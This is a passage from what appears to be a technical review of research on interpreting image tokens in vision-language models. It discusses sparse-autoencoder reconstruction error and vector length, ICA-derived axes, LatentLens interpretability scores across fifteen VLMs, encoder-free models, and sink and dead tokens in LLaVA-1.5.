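Reconstruction error depends on vector length. If an image token points in the same direction as a text token but is ten times as long, and the SAE recovers the same proportion of each, the image token's squared error is a hundred times as large. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured an average length of about 40 for image tokens entering LLaVA-1.5, compared with 1.08 for text. If the SAE recovered the same proportion of both, that difference alone would multiply the squared error by about 1,400.

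Greater length can also increase the number of active features. Suppose a feature turns on when its score passes 1. A text token that scores 0.5 leaves it off, but an image token with the same direction and ten times the length scores 5 and turns it on. Both signs of a poor fit can therefore appear without any difference in direction.

Dividing the error by the squared length of the token would correct the first problem:

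$$\frac{\|\mathbf{v} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}.$$

It would not correct the second. Scaling the image tokens down to the typical length of text tokens before running the SAE would address both, and would take little extra work in either study.

Long vectors also change direction slowly. In most current language models, each layer normalises its input before computing an update, so the update has about the same size for long and short vectors. If the update has length $C$ and makes an angle $\phi$ with the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, then the hidden state turns by an angle $\theta$ with

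$$\tan\theta = \frac{C \sin\phi}{\|\mathbf{h}\| + C\cos\phi}.$$

An update of length 1 perpendicular to the token turns a text token of length 1.08 by about 43 degrees and an image token of length 40 by 1.4 degrees. Li and colleagues call this "representational inertia". They found that image tokens change more slowly than text tokens in several VLMs, and that the difference was smaller in models where image and text tokens were closer in length.

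Slow turning might partly explain why the fit comes late in Gemma-2 and is absent in LLaMA. Krojer and colleagues found image tokens with vector lengths above 100,000 in some models based on LLaMA3 or Qwen2, while the maximum in their OLMo models was about 1,000. In the LLaMA3 models, the longest tokens were already present at the input, so the language model's layers had not produced them. If the projectors that Kravets and colleagues trained for LLaMA-3.1 also produced very long vectors, 32 layers might not be enough to turn them towards text.

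Shorter image tokens could also explain LLaMA's better answers under VISTA. Shortening the tokens easily lowers the reconstruction error, and Li and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5 on a range of benchmarks just by matching the lengths of image and text tokens. Training one projector with VISTA and another with only a penalty on length would show how much the text features contribute.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

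An SAE learns to rebuild the hidden states in its training data and may fail on others. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a mixture of image and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, using 1.2 million captioned images. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, with an average of five active per token.

They then replaced the model's image tokens with the SAE's copies and tested it on three benchmarks of questions about images, where accuracy fell only slightly. This suggests that image tokens can be sums of a few features if those features are learned from image tokens. The evidence is stronger for the earlier layers they tested, because erasing the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected how coherently the model described pictures.

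When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. They attribute this to the SAE's training text, which consisted mainly of captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions. The SAE failed on these questions even though they were meaningful to the model, so a text SAE's failure on image tokens does not show that those tokens are meaningless.

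SAEs trained on both image and text tokens can also show how much the two have in common. For a sample of features, human raters judged whether the images and text that activated each feature matched. Image and text features were mostly separate, but the share of matching features rose with depth.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found more overlap in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5. Features that were active when the model defined a clock were often also active when it described a picture of one. But the researchers took the features for the picture description from the words of the model's answer, where text features are expected, so the overlap is weak evidence about the image tokens.

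#### Missing features

A text SAE can describe image tokens only with the features it has. Kravets and colleagues note that a rare concept may activate a broader feature, so a patch showing a heron might activate the feature for birds. This would count as a success in the matching rate. Other content, probably including exact locations in a picture, may have no feature at all because text rarely requires it.

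Training an SAE directly on image tokens avoids this gap. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes SAEs with 6,144 features for image tokens at layer 26 of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google VLM. But new features need new labels, and pictures make labelling harder. A feature that is active on photographs of running greyhounds could stand for dogs, greyhounds or running. Kravets and colleagues reused text SAEs mainly to avoid this problem, but also because relabelling the features for Gemma-2-2B would take about half a million requests to a language model.

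### Finding axes without any text

Kitano and colleagues went further and searched without any text. They used independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method that looks for directions in a set of vectors. It needs no vocabulary, sentences or labels until it has found the directions.

Let $\mathbf{H}$ be a table with one row per image token and one column per dimension of the hidden state. ICA subtracts the average row $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and looks for a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that gives every token a score on each of $k$ axes:

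$$\mathbf{S} = (\mathbf{H} - \bar{\mathbf{h}})\,\mathbf{W}.$$

Independent component analysis chooses axes that make the scores as independent of each other as possible, so knowing a token's score on one axis helps little in predicting its score on another. The algorithm first rescales the data so that every direction has the same spread. It then looks for axes on which the distribution of scores is far from a bell curve. Scores on an axis for zebras would fit this description, because most tokens would score close to zero and a few would score very high.

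Kitano and colleagues ran ICA separately at every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, usually with 740 axes. They used 740 COCO photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object. For LLaVA, this gives about 426,000 image tokens per layer.

To interpret an axis, they looked at the 100 tokens with the highest scores. They used two criteria:

- An axis is object-selective if most of the 100 tokens lie on the same kind of object, according to COCO's outlines.
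- An axis is position-selective if the tokens' locations in their pictures have a standard deviation smaller than the width of one token's region.

In Qwen3-VL, Kitano and colleagues found axes for broccoli and zebras, and others for the upper left and lower right of the picture. Two more axes picked out black regions. These two are only examples, since the researchers did not count the colour axes.

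The position axes are the clearest example of what a word lookup would miss, since no vocabulary entry names an exact spot in the picture. A colour axis is less novel, because a lens can return "black". But the axis groups black regions on different objects, whereas a lens may return the object's name instead of the colour.

#### How the axes change with depth

The shares of object and position axes follow different patterns in the three models.

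| Model | Object-selective axes | Position-selective axes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Common in early layers, then fewer, and still few in late layers | Increasingly common, with a much higher share in late layers |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Common in early layers, fewer in the middle, then more again | Fewer than in Qwen and fairly steady |
| Gemma-3-4B | Common in early layers, fewer in the middle, then more again | Fewer than in Qwen and fairly steady |

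Kitano and colleagues repeated the analysis for Qwen with 74 and 265 axes, running the 74-axis version from five random starting points. The percentages changed with the number of axes, but object axes remained more common in early layers and position axes in late ones. Kitano and colleagues did not report these checks for LLaVA or Gemma.

The position criterion is stricter for LLaVA than for the other two. LLaVA's grid has 24 tokens per side, so the limit is about 4% of the picture's width. Gemma's grid has 16 per side, so its limit is about 6%, and Qwen's average of 265 tokens implies a limit similar to Gemma's. The stricter limit could lower LLaVA's count, but it cannot explain the difference between Qwen and Gemma.

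The object criterion has a different weakness, because it doesn't require the 100 tokens to come from different pictures. A large zebra can cover more than 100 of LLaVA's image tokens, so an axis that responds to one photograph could count as a zebra axis. The concern is greater because there are as many axes as photographs. Kitano and colleagues' examples span several pictures, and the result with 74 axes also eases the concern, but requiring a minimum number of pictures per axis would settle the question. Position axes don't have this problem, since one picture has only about a dozen tokens in such a small area.

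#### Fewer object axes can still mean the same information

An object can be easy to identify even if no single axis stands for it, so the falling share of object axes doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses information about objects. Suppose one axis responds to striped things and another to four-legged animals. Neither counts as object-selective, because the top tokens of the first include shirts and awnings, and those of the second include horses and dogs. But a token that scores high on both is very probably a zebra.

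An increase in one share can also lower another. Every layer has 740 axes, and an axis whose top tokens all come from one small part of the picture will rarely have a majority from one kind of object. As more of Qwen's axes become position-selective, fewer are left that could be object-selective.

A classifier that can combine all the directions is a better test of whether the information is still there. Rajaram and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object from the average image token in LLaVA-NeXT. Throughout the model, their accuracy was similar to that of classifiers built directly on good vision encoders. Kitano and colleagues therefore suggest that object information may become more spread out in the middle layers.

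ICA and the text SAEs differ most in the early layers. Kitano and colleagues found many object axes there in all three of their models, while Venhoff and colleagues found that text features fitted Gemma-2's early image tokens badly. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models are different. But early image tokens could well separate zebras from broccoli along directions that a text SAE does not contain. This possibility matters for the dispute over whether image tokens align with language early or late, and running ICA on Venhoff and colleagues' model would be a simple way to test it.

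## How the results change with depth and model

Some studies find meaningful image tokens in the early layers and others only in the late ones. These studies mostly used different models and methods, so it is hard to tell which causes the disagreement. Krojer and colleagues separated the effects of model and method by applying the same three lenses to nine VLMs built from six parts.

### Nine VLMs with frozen language models

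The experiments combined three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone. For each pair, only a three-layer projector was trained, and everything else stayed frozen. Training ran for 12,000 steps of eight examples each on PixMo-Cap, a set of images with captions that average 167 words.

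The table gives the percentage of image tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable. Each range covers all three encoders.

| Language model | Embedding lookup, all layers | Logit lens, early layers | Logit lens, late layers | LatentLens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62 | Under 25 | 60–80 | Mostly 60–85, about 53 at the last layer for some encoders |
| LLaMA3-8B | 20–50 | Under 25 | Much higher with CLIP, still low with SigLIP and DINOv2 | Mostly 60–85 |
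| Qwen2-7B | Under 20 | Under 25 | Much higher with CLIP and DINOv2, still low with SigLIP | Mostly 60–85 |

The depth at which image tokens seem to become meaningful depends heavily on the lens. On OLMo, the logit lens gives few fitting words in the early layers and many at layers 24 and 30, but LatentLens gives fitting words for most of the same tokens at the input. The late rise with the logit lens is better explained by the hidden states moving closer to the output matrix, which makes them easier for that lens to read, than by the language model gradually working out what the picture shows.

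Veikherman and colleagues found that a plate became recognisable through the logit lens only in the middle layers, which they regard as consistent with earlier work that places meaning in the middle to late layers. A different lens might have made the plate recognisable in much earlier layers. Running LatentLens on the same patches would test this.

The LatentLens curves are flat because image tokens in these nine models change direction very little on their way through the language model. Their cosine similarity to their own input vector often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. Reading an image token at layers 1, 2, 4 and 8 is therefore a bit like reading the same vector four times, so the agreement between layers adds much less evidence than four independent tests would.

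The choice of language model makes a large difference to embedding lookup. A researcher who started with Qwen2 would find fitting words for fewer than one image token in five, and could reasonably give up on the idea that image tokens resemble words. Krojer and colleagues nearly gave up on it. They say they had assumed from earlier papers that the input matrix would not work, and had spent months on artificial images of coloured squares. They were surprised by the results when they tried natural photographs, which they happened to do with OLMo and CLIP.

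The encoder matters as well, at least for the logit lens. LLaMA3's late layers become readable with CLIP but not with SigLIP or DINOv2. Vector length might contribute, because a long vector changes direction slowly and may never get close to the output matrix. OLMo, where the logit lens works best, also has the shortest image token vectors. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the logit lens still works in the late layers of Qwen2 with DINOv2, which produces the longest vectors with every language model.

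The largest published difference between LatentLens averages is 15 points, between LLaMA3 with SigLIP and LLaMA3 with DINOv2. Averaging over layers adds little precision when the tokens hardly change, so this difference is not much larger than the sampling margin of about 13 points.

### An encoder that never saw text

DINOv2 does surprisingly well, because it was trained without captions and so nothing pushed it to represent a dog in a way that suits the word "dog". The only text used to connect it to the language model was in the projector's 96,000 training examples. That was enough to make its image tokens about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP.

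The captions tell a different story. GPT-4o graded each model's captions for 300 images on a ten-point scale, with these averages:

| Language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 6.60 | 6.75 | 4.30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.79 | 6.95 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.08 | 6.77 | 4.54 |

Using DINOv2 lowers the score by more than two points, whichever language model it is paired with. Changing the language model moves the score by half a point at most. Krojer and colleagues conclude that caption quality does not correlate with interpretability.

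One likely reason is that the interpretability score doesn't measure precision. When a picture contains written text, LatentLens returns the exact words for OLMo with CLIP, but for DINOv2 it returns generic words such as "screenshot". GPT-5 could accept either, since both relate to the picture, but a caption writer needs to know what the text says. DINOv2 may distinguish buildings from trees but lose the details needed for a good caption. This would fit Merullo and colleagues' older finding that captions based on BEIT, another encoder trained without captions, often named a close relative of the right animal.

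A published example is also consistent with this explanation. For a photograph of a busy square, the caption from LLaMA3 with DINOv2 mentioned the golden building, the clock tower and the fountain, and scored 7 out of 10. Captions from two other models scored 8. LLaMA3 with DINOv2 apparently had no difficulty identifying the large objects in that scene. Counting the exact or specific words for each encoder would test the explanation, but the published scores only record whether at least one word was related to the image.

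### Six released models

The nine trained VLMs are simpler than the ones people use. The developers of Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, trained it in several stages on 1.4 trillion tokens, updating both the vision encoder and the language model. Krojer and colleagues therefore applied the lenses to six released models. They give joint ranges for two pairs of models, which the table repeats.

| Model | LatentLens, average over layers | After the November 2026 correction |
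|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% | Not reported |
| Molmo-72B | 78% | Not reported |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55–62% | Roughly 50–80% at every layer |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33–35% | Roughly 50–80% at every layer |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% | Roughly 50–80% at every layer |

LatentLens had the highest average on all six models. Embedding lookup and the logit lens typically reached 11 to 35%, but embedding lookup reached 70% on Molmo-72B.

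The released models averaged about 58% before the correction. Since the average for all 15 VLMs was 68%, the nine trained ones must have averaged about 75%. Most of this gap comes from the two models in the bottom rows, whose scores have since changed, so it is weak evidence that extensive training makes image tokens less like text.

#### Which language model Molmo uses

Krojer and colleagues attribute Molmo's high scores to its "OLMo backbone", which would make Molmo the closest match to their own models. They give the same reason for the 70% that embedding lookup reached on Molmo-72B. This is a mistake, since the Allen Institute for AI's official documentation, *Molmo 7B D 0924*, lists Qwen2-7B as the language model, and the institute's *Molmo 72B* lists Qwen2-72B. The version built on OLMo, described in the institute's *Molmo 7B-O*, was not among the six.

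The explanation no longer holds, but the scores are probably unaffected. LatentLens can only compare vectors of equal length, and hidden states have 4,096 numbers in OLMo-7B but 3,584 in Qwen2-7B, the language model in Molmo-7B-D. An index from OLMo therefore could not have worked on Molmo-7B-D.

Molmo-72B's 70% is surprising for a model built on Qwen2, because the frozen Qwen2-7B models stayed under 20% with embedding lookup. Something about the larger Qwen2 or Molmo's training must have brought image tokens closer to the input matrix. Molmo-7B-D had the same kind of training and apparently didn't show the effect, which suggests that the larger language model is the cause, though one model is weak evidence.

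The correction also makes Molmo-7B-D more useful as evidence. Like one of the nine trained VLMs, it combines Qwen2-7B with CLIP, and its training data included the same kind of captions. The main difference is that Molmo's developers trained much more than a projector. Its 86% is slightly above the 60 to 85% range of the frozen models, so extensive training doesn't necessarily make image tokens harder to read. However, if the test images came from PixMo-Cap, as they did for the nine trained models, they resembled Molmo's training data more than that of the other released models.

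#### Does size matter?

In the original results, larger models seemed to have less interpretable image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored far below the 7B models, and Krojer and colleagues left the question of why larger models had "less consistent trends across layers" to future work.

Their November 2026 update removes most of the basis for this. Hubs caused the drops, and z-scoring largely removed them in all three affected models. One of the three, Qwen2-VL, has only 7 billion parameters, so hubs are not specific to large models. Molmo-72B, the largest of the six, never had the problem to the same degree.

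The data also don't allow a clean comparison of model sizes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B belongs to a later generation than Qwen2-VL-7B, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B differs from LLaVA-1.5-7B in its language model and image processing as well as its size. The two Molmo models allow the fairest comparison, but their 8-point difference is within the sampling error for 100 patches per layer.

The corrected scores shouldn't be ranked against the uncorrected ones either, because Krojer and colleagues applied z-scoring only to the three models with the largest drops, and it might raise or lower the scores of the other twelve. The overall average of 68% was calculated before the correction. If the three corrected models each averaged 65%, the overall average would rise to between 72 and 73%. For now, the data are compatible with larger models being slightly more interpretable, slightly less, or the same.

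### Retraining the same pair

The same two networks can be connected in many ways, because a projector's starting weights and the order of its training data are random. Krojer and colleagues retrained OLMo with CLIP several times, changing one thing in each run. The original version scored 72.3%. For each new version, they also counted how many of a token's five nearest neighbours matched those in the original, comparing both vocabulary entries and complete phrases.

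| Change | Interpretable tokens, in points | Same entry, out of 5 | Same phrase, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Linear projector | −0.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Only the first sentence of each caption | −2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Language model also trained | +5.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Changing the seed replaced half of the neighbours but left the score unchanged. The new neighbours were still very similar in meaning to the old ones, so a patch that matched "clocks" in one run might match "tower" in the next. The exact words LatentLens returns therefore depend partly on the training seed. An analysis that depends on a particular word, such as a count of patches labelled "clock", should be repeated with several seeds.

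The baseline for the other overlaps is 2.5 of 5 neighbours, the overlap between the original and a retrained copy of the same design. A linear projector shares 2.1 with the original, so nearly all the change comes from retraining and very little from removing the projector's extra layers.

The linear result is the most informative of the four. A single matrix produced just as many interpretable tokens as the three-layer network, so the structure that makes them readable must already be present in CLIP's output. This extends Merullo and colleagues' finding about captions to interpretability. Krojer and colleagues did not try a single matrix with DINOv2, where the same result would be more surprising.

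Shorter captions hardly mattered either. The type of task did, as the model trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" showed.

Before the experiment, Krojer and colleagues thought that training the language model could move the score in either direction. The score might fall if the model's weights specialised in handling images, because image tokens would then have less need to resemble words. It might rise if the language model acted as an extension of the projector and made the match easier. The gain of 5.5 points favours the second possibility, but only weakly. Each variation was a single run with one pair of networks, and another of their experiments shows how far the score can move without any obvious cause.

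### When interpretable tokens appear during training

In that experiment, they retrained the projector between CLIP and OLMo from scratch, saved it at four points during training, and measured the percentage of interpretable tokens at each point.

| Training step | Examples seen | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–31 | All nine depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 28.1 |
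| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 71.3 |

The score fell by almost 4 points between steps 6,000 and 12,000. More training probably didn't make the tokens worse, so the drop looks like ordinary variation. Variation of that size makes the 5.5 points from training the language model less impressive.

At step 1,000, after 8,000 examples, two thirds of the image tokens had a fitting word at the input and after the first layer, but only 17% did in the later layers. Only the projector changed between steps 1,000 and 6,000, so it must have learned to produce vectors that stay readable after the language model has processed them. Krojer and colleagues describe this as alignment that forms at the input and later "propagates" to deeper layers, although those layers were frozen.

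Vector length could explain this, since the language model's layers turn short vectors much faster than long ones. If the projector produced short vectors at step 1,000 and longer ones later, only the later ones would have kept their direction. Measuring the length of the image tokens at the saved steps would quickly test this. Alternatively, the early vectors may have been too similar to each other, and the layers pushed them all towards a few hubs. Counting the distinct neighbours at each step would show whether that happened.

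Either way, image tokens can match fitting words at the input but not in later layers. At step 1,000, this model would have looked almost fully aligned at the input but probably like a failure at layer 16. Krojer and colleagues saved no versions between steps 1,000 and 6,000 and give no caption scores for the intermediate versions they did save, so we don't know whether the model could already describe pictures when only its first layers were readable.

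### What the words name at each depth

In the nine models with frozen language models, Krojer and colleagues found little change across layers in what the words are about. The share of interpretable tokens could have stayed constant even if the words had changed, for example if a token matched "brown" early on, "dog" in the middle and "pet" near the end.

| Kind of word | Share in early layers | Share in late layers |
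|---|---|---|
| Concrete (visible in the box) | About 70–75% of accepted words | About the same |
| Nouns | About 45–50% of all matches | About the same |
| Proper nouns | 10–20% | About the same |
| Verbs | 10–15% | About the same |
| Colours | 5–6% | About 3% |
| Shapes and textures | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The paper's figures for concrete words are slightly inconsistent. It reports an average of 70 to 75% for the nine trained models but 65% when Qwen2-VL is included, and adding one model could hardly lower the average that much. The lack of change with depth holds whichever figure is right.

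Colour words are the exception, with their share falling by almost half. The model may still keep the colour, because the count covers only the five nearest neighbours, and "brown" can drop out when "dog" and "puppy" move closer. When Veikherman and colleagues compared colours only with other colours, the right one could be clearest near the end of the model, as in Qwen2.5-VL. Such a colour might still not appear in a LatentLens list.

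The results are somewhat different for Qwen2-VL, whose language model was fine-tuned. Its concrete share lies between 62 and 78% and is lowest in layers 26 and 27, the last two tested, where abstract words become more common. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the language model may have learned to make image content more abstract in deeper layers. This is plausible, since image tokens also change much more in this model. Their similarity to the input vector falls from 0.96 to 0.10, whereas in the frozen models it stays high for much longer.

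A less interesting possible explanation is that a hub for a generic word such as "background" may have raised the abstract share without any abstraction taking place. Qwen2-VL is one of the three models that have hubs, and the published word counts don't include the later correction. Repeating the count after z-scoring would show whether hubs explain the result.

### The same layer does different work in different models

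Although the curves are flat, experiments on other parts of the model show that the language model's layers do a lot with the image, at depths that differ between models.

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) studied the last token of the prompt, where the model has to combine the image and the question. They showed three VLMs photographs of dogs and asked whether the image contained an animal. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the dog's breed from the last token's hidden state. Then they changed the wording of the question and checked at which layers the classifier stopped working.

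In LLaVA-1.5, rewording the question made little difference in layers 1 to 4. By layer 13, replacing "show" with "feature" reduced accuracy by about 40%, so the question and the image had become entangled. Yu and Lee also asked for "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no". With this change, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell, which they interpret as the model determining the answer before its format.

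A version of LLaVA-NeXT built on LLaMA3 had the same stages at similar depths, although it uses about four times as many image tokens and a language model with different training data. Qwen2-VL also had the same stages, but the first took up fewer layers and working out the answer took up more. Yu and Lee attribute this shift to the language model's architecture, which is only a reasonable guess because the three models differ in several other ways.

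*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) found a related difference between LLaVA and a later model, LLaVA-OneVision. It compared removing the image tokens from a range of layers with only stopping text tokens from attending to them. In layers 6 to 12 of OneVision, removing the image tokens badly damaged performance, while blocking attention from the text had no effect. These layers must therefore do something useful to the image tokens before the text draws on them. In LLaVA, this processing happens while the text is drawing on the image tokens.

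Layer numbers therefore don't transfer well from one model to another. Layer 8 may come before the text has picked up anything from the image in one VLM and well after that in another. Krojer and colleagues plot their curves for released models against relative depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the end. This adjusts for different numbers of layers, but not for stages that take up a larger share of the layers in some models than in others.

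### Models without a vision encoder

All 15 VLMs have a vision encoder, which does most of the object recognition before the language model receives anything. This may be the main reason their image tokens are interpretable from the start. Researchers could test this on Gemma 4 12B, which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the only model in its family without an encoder.

The matrix that replaces the encoder turns the 6,912 colour values of a patch into a vector of 3,840 numbers. It can detect that a patch is mostly brown or brighter at the top, but not that it shows a dog, because a dog's pixels change completely with the lighting and the angle. If a lens found "dog" at the input of this model, it would most likely be by chance.

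In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the early layers take over the encoder's job. They studied Gemma 4 12B, which has 48 layers, and Inkling-Small, a 42-layer model from Thinking Machines Lab that processes 40-by-40-pixel patches with a small four-layer network. Both models also accept sound.

A separate encoder would process an image in the same way whatever text came with it. To test for this, Harwath and colleagues placed different texts before 797 photographs: blank space, a correct caption, or captions of other photographs. They compared the resulting image tokens at each layer with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ are tables of the same image tokens under two different texts, with each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

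$$\mathrm{CKA}(\mathbf{X}, \mathbf{Y}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{X}\|_F^2}{\|\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X}\|_F \, \|\mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{Y}\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both tables, and it approaches 0 as the patterns become unrelated.

In Gemma, CKA stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then fell quickly. In Inkling-Small, the text had almost no effect on the image tokens until layer 10 and only a slight effect after that. The test with wrong captions was rather lenient, because Harwath and colleagues averaged the image tokens over 60 captions, which would cancel many of the differences that individual captions cause. The test with correct captions doesn't have this weakness.

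They then checked whether the early layers need to see the different inputs together. They used 1,142 questions that can be answered only by combining a picture with a recording, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Process the picture, the recording and the question separately up to layer $L$, with padding in place of the missing parts.
2. Put the three sets of hidden states together.
3. Let the remaining layers process them jointly and produce the answer.

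When the models processed all the inputs jointly from the start, Gemma answered 40.4% of questions correctly and Inkling-Small 43.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Keeping the inputs separate until about layer 12 barely changed accuracy. Keeping them separate for longer reduced Gemma's accuracy to the level of guessing and Inkling-Small's to about 37%. The first dozen layers therefore behave much like separate encoders, although nobody designed them to.

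Gemma's early layers are not especially good image encoders. Harwath and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Gemma's hidden states and, among the first 12 layers, got the best overall results at layer 10. Across ten image tasks, layer 10 averaged 58.4, compared with 70.1 for a small version of DINOv2 and 73.6 for a small version of SigLIP2. It did well at identifying types of land in satellite images (83.2%, against 81.7% for DINOv2 and 86.4% for SigLIP2) but poorly at identifying cat and dog breeds (53.7%, against 94.1% and 92.9%).

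None of this involved reading image tokens in words, but it does lead to a prediction. With LatentLens, Gemma 4 12B should have few interpretable tokens at the input beyond colours, and the share of interpretable tokens should rise over the first 10 to 12 layers. That would mean the flat curve of the other 15 models reflects their encoders. If Gemma's tokens matched object words from the first layer, something would probably be wrong with the lens or the judge. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction between layers that construct a representation of the image and layers that use one an encoder has already built.

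### Designs still to be tested

Krojer and colleagues expect that their results may not hold for VLMs with other connectors, such as a Q-Former or a Perceiver. These modules use a fixed set of learned queries to collect information from the entire image, so their output vectors don't belong to particular patches. There would be no box to show GPT-5, and the judging method would have to change.

The 15 VLMs also include no model trained on images and text together from the start, and none like PaliGemma, whose image tokens can attend to the prompt. Testing PaliGemma would require several questions per picture. Newer models with the usual design are easier to test. Krojer and colleagues already provide text indexes for Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B, and they say that judging 100 patches costs about a dollar.

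Outside researchers cannot apply a lens to closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because a lens requires the hidden states and the public versions of these models return only their finished output. The companies behind them could run the same tests internally, but none has published results. The largest model with a LatentLens score so far is Molmo-72B, released in 2024.

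## Checking that the content belongs to the patch and that the model uses it

When a lens returns "dog" for an image token over a dog, the word fits, but it might come from another part of the picture, and the model might answer questions about the dog without using that token. Researchers can test both possibilities by removing tokens, blocking attention between them or editing their content, and checking whether the answers change.

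### Which image tokens carry content

Fan and colleagues sorted the image tokens that enter LLaVA-1.5 into three groups: sink, dead and alive. Sink and dead tokens, which together make up about 40% of the tokens, stay nearly the same from picture to picture.

| Group | Approximate share | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 10% | Very long vectors in CLIP's last layer, or extreme values in a few dimensions inside the language model |
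| Dead | 30% | The largest cluster of near-identical tokens in each picture |
| Alive | 60% | Everything else |

A "sink" is a token that collects spare attention. Attention weights always add up to one, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier position is relevant. In language models, much of it goes to the start-of-text marker. Some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 serve the same purpose, and their hidden states, like the marker's, have a very large value in dimension 1415 or 2533. Fan and colleagues divide that value by the root mean square of all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state and count the token as a sink if the result is above 20. At that threshold, the single dimension accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length.

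These tokens start to act as sinks only after layer 2, when their vectors point in almost the same direction as the opening marker's. But they are already similar across pictures at the input, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. CLIP has its own sinks, with vector lengths above 75 in its last layer, and the language model largely ignores them.

To find dead tokens, Fan and colleagues grouped tokens whose cosine similarity to a chosen token was at least 0.9. One cluster contained about 30% of the tokens in each picture and hardly differed from one picture to the next. Its tokens barely change as they pass through the language model, and they receive less than 8% of the attention from text to image.

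The alive group contains all the remaining tokens, so 60% is best read as an upper limit on the share of useful tokens. A patch of bare wall counts as alive if its vector differs enough from the others.

#### What happens without them

Fan and colleagues then removed each group at the input and ran the model on 12 benchmarks. The last row of the table is a control in which they removed randomly chosen tokens that weren't dead, matching the number of dead tokens.

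| Removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding false claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many others | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 evidently doesn't need its sink or dead tokens for these tasks. Removing the dead tokens improves results, but nearly all of the gain comes from locating objects, where the model has to draw a box around something like "the man on the left". Fan and colleagues suggest that dead tokens are a distraction, which is hard to reconcile with how little attention those tokens receive.

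The control removed between 40 and 50% of the tokens that might carry content, and the average fell by only 2.6 points. Neighbouring tokens must therefore contain much of the same information. This matters for testing a lens, because the model may have been using a token's content even if removing that token doesn't change the answer.

#### How far the grouping extends

In the appendix to their CVPR paper, Fan and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-13B has the same clusters as the 7B version, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL do not. The 40% is therefore a finding about LLaVA-1.5, and probably about CLIP, since the dead tokens separate from the others around layer 21 of that encoder. The abstract on the conference site makes a broader claim, describing "a consistent token structure across models".

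In LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues found 72.3% of image tokens interpretable when they joined OLMo to CLIP. If every VLM with CLIP had these clusters, only about 60% of that model's tokens would differ between pictures, fewer than were found interpretable. Perhaps the dead tokens don't form in that model, or GPT-5 may have accepted words like "background" for tokens that are the same in every picture. Counting how many of the accepted tokens belong to one large cluster would show which explanation is right.

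### Do sink tokens summarise the picture?

Neo and colleagues describe earlier work by Darcet and colleagues, who found background patches in CLIP with unusually long vectors, which they called register tokens. These tokens seemed to encode features of the whole image. If a VLM relied on them, a lens applied to the patches of a dog would miss most of the model's information about the dog.

Fan and colleagues reject this view for LLaVA-1.5, partly because a summary of a picture should change with the picture, and the sinks barely do. They averaged the CLIP sinks in each of 1,000 pictures, and any two averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

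This argument is weaker than it looks, because the vectors are long. Image tokens entering LLaVA-1.5 have an average length of about 40. Two vectors of that length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are

$$40\sqrt{2(1 - 0.99)} \approx 5.7$$

apart, which is five times the length of a typical text token. There is room for a lot of information in a difference of that size. The two invented image tokens in the earlier example of a hub were almost as similar (0.98), yet they differed in whether they were closer to "dog" or "sky".

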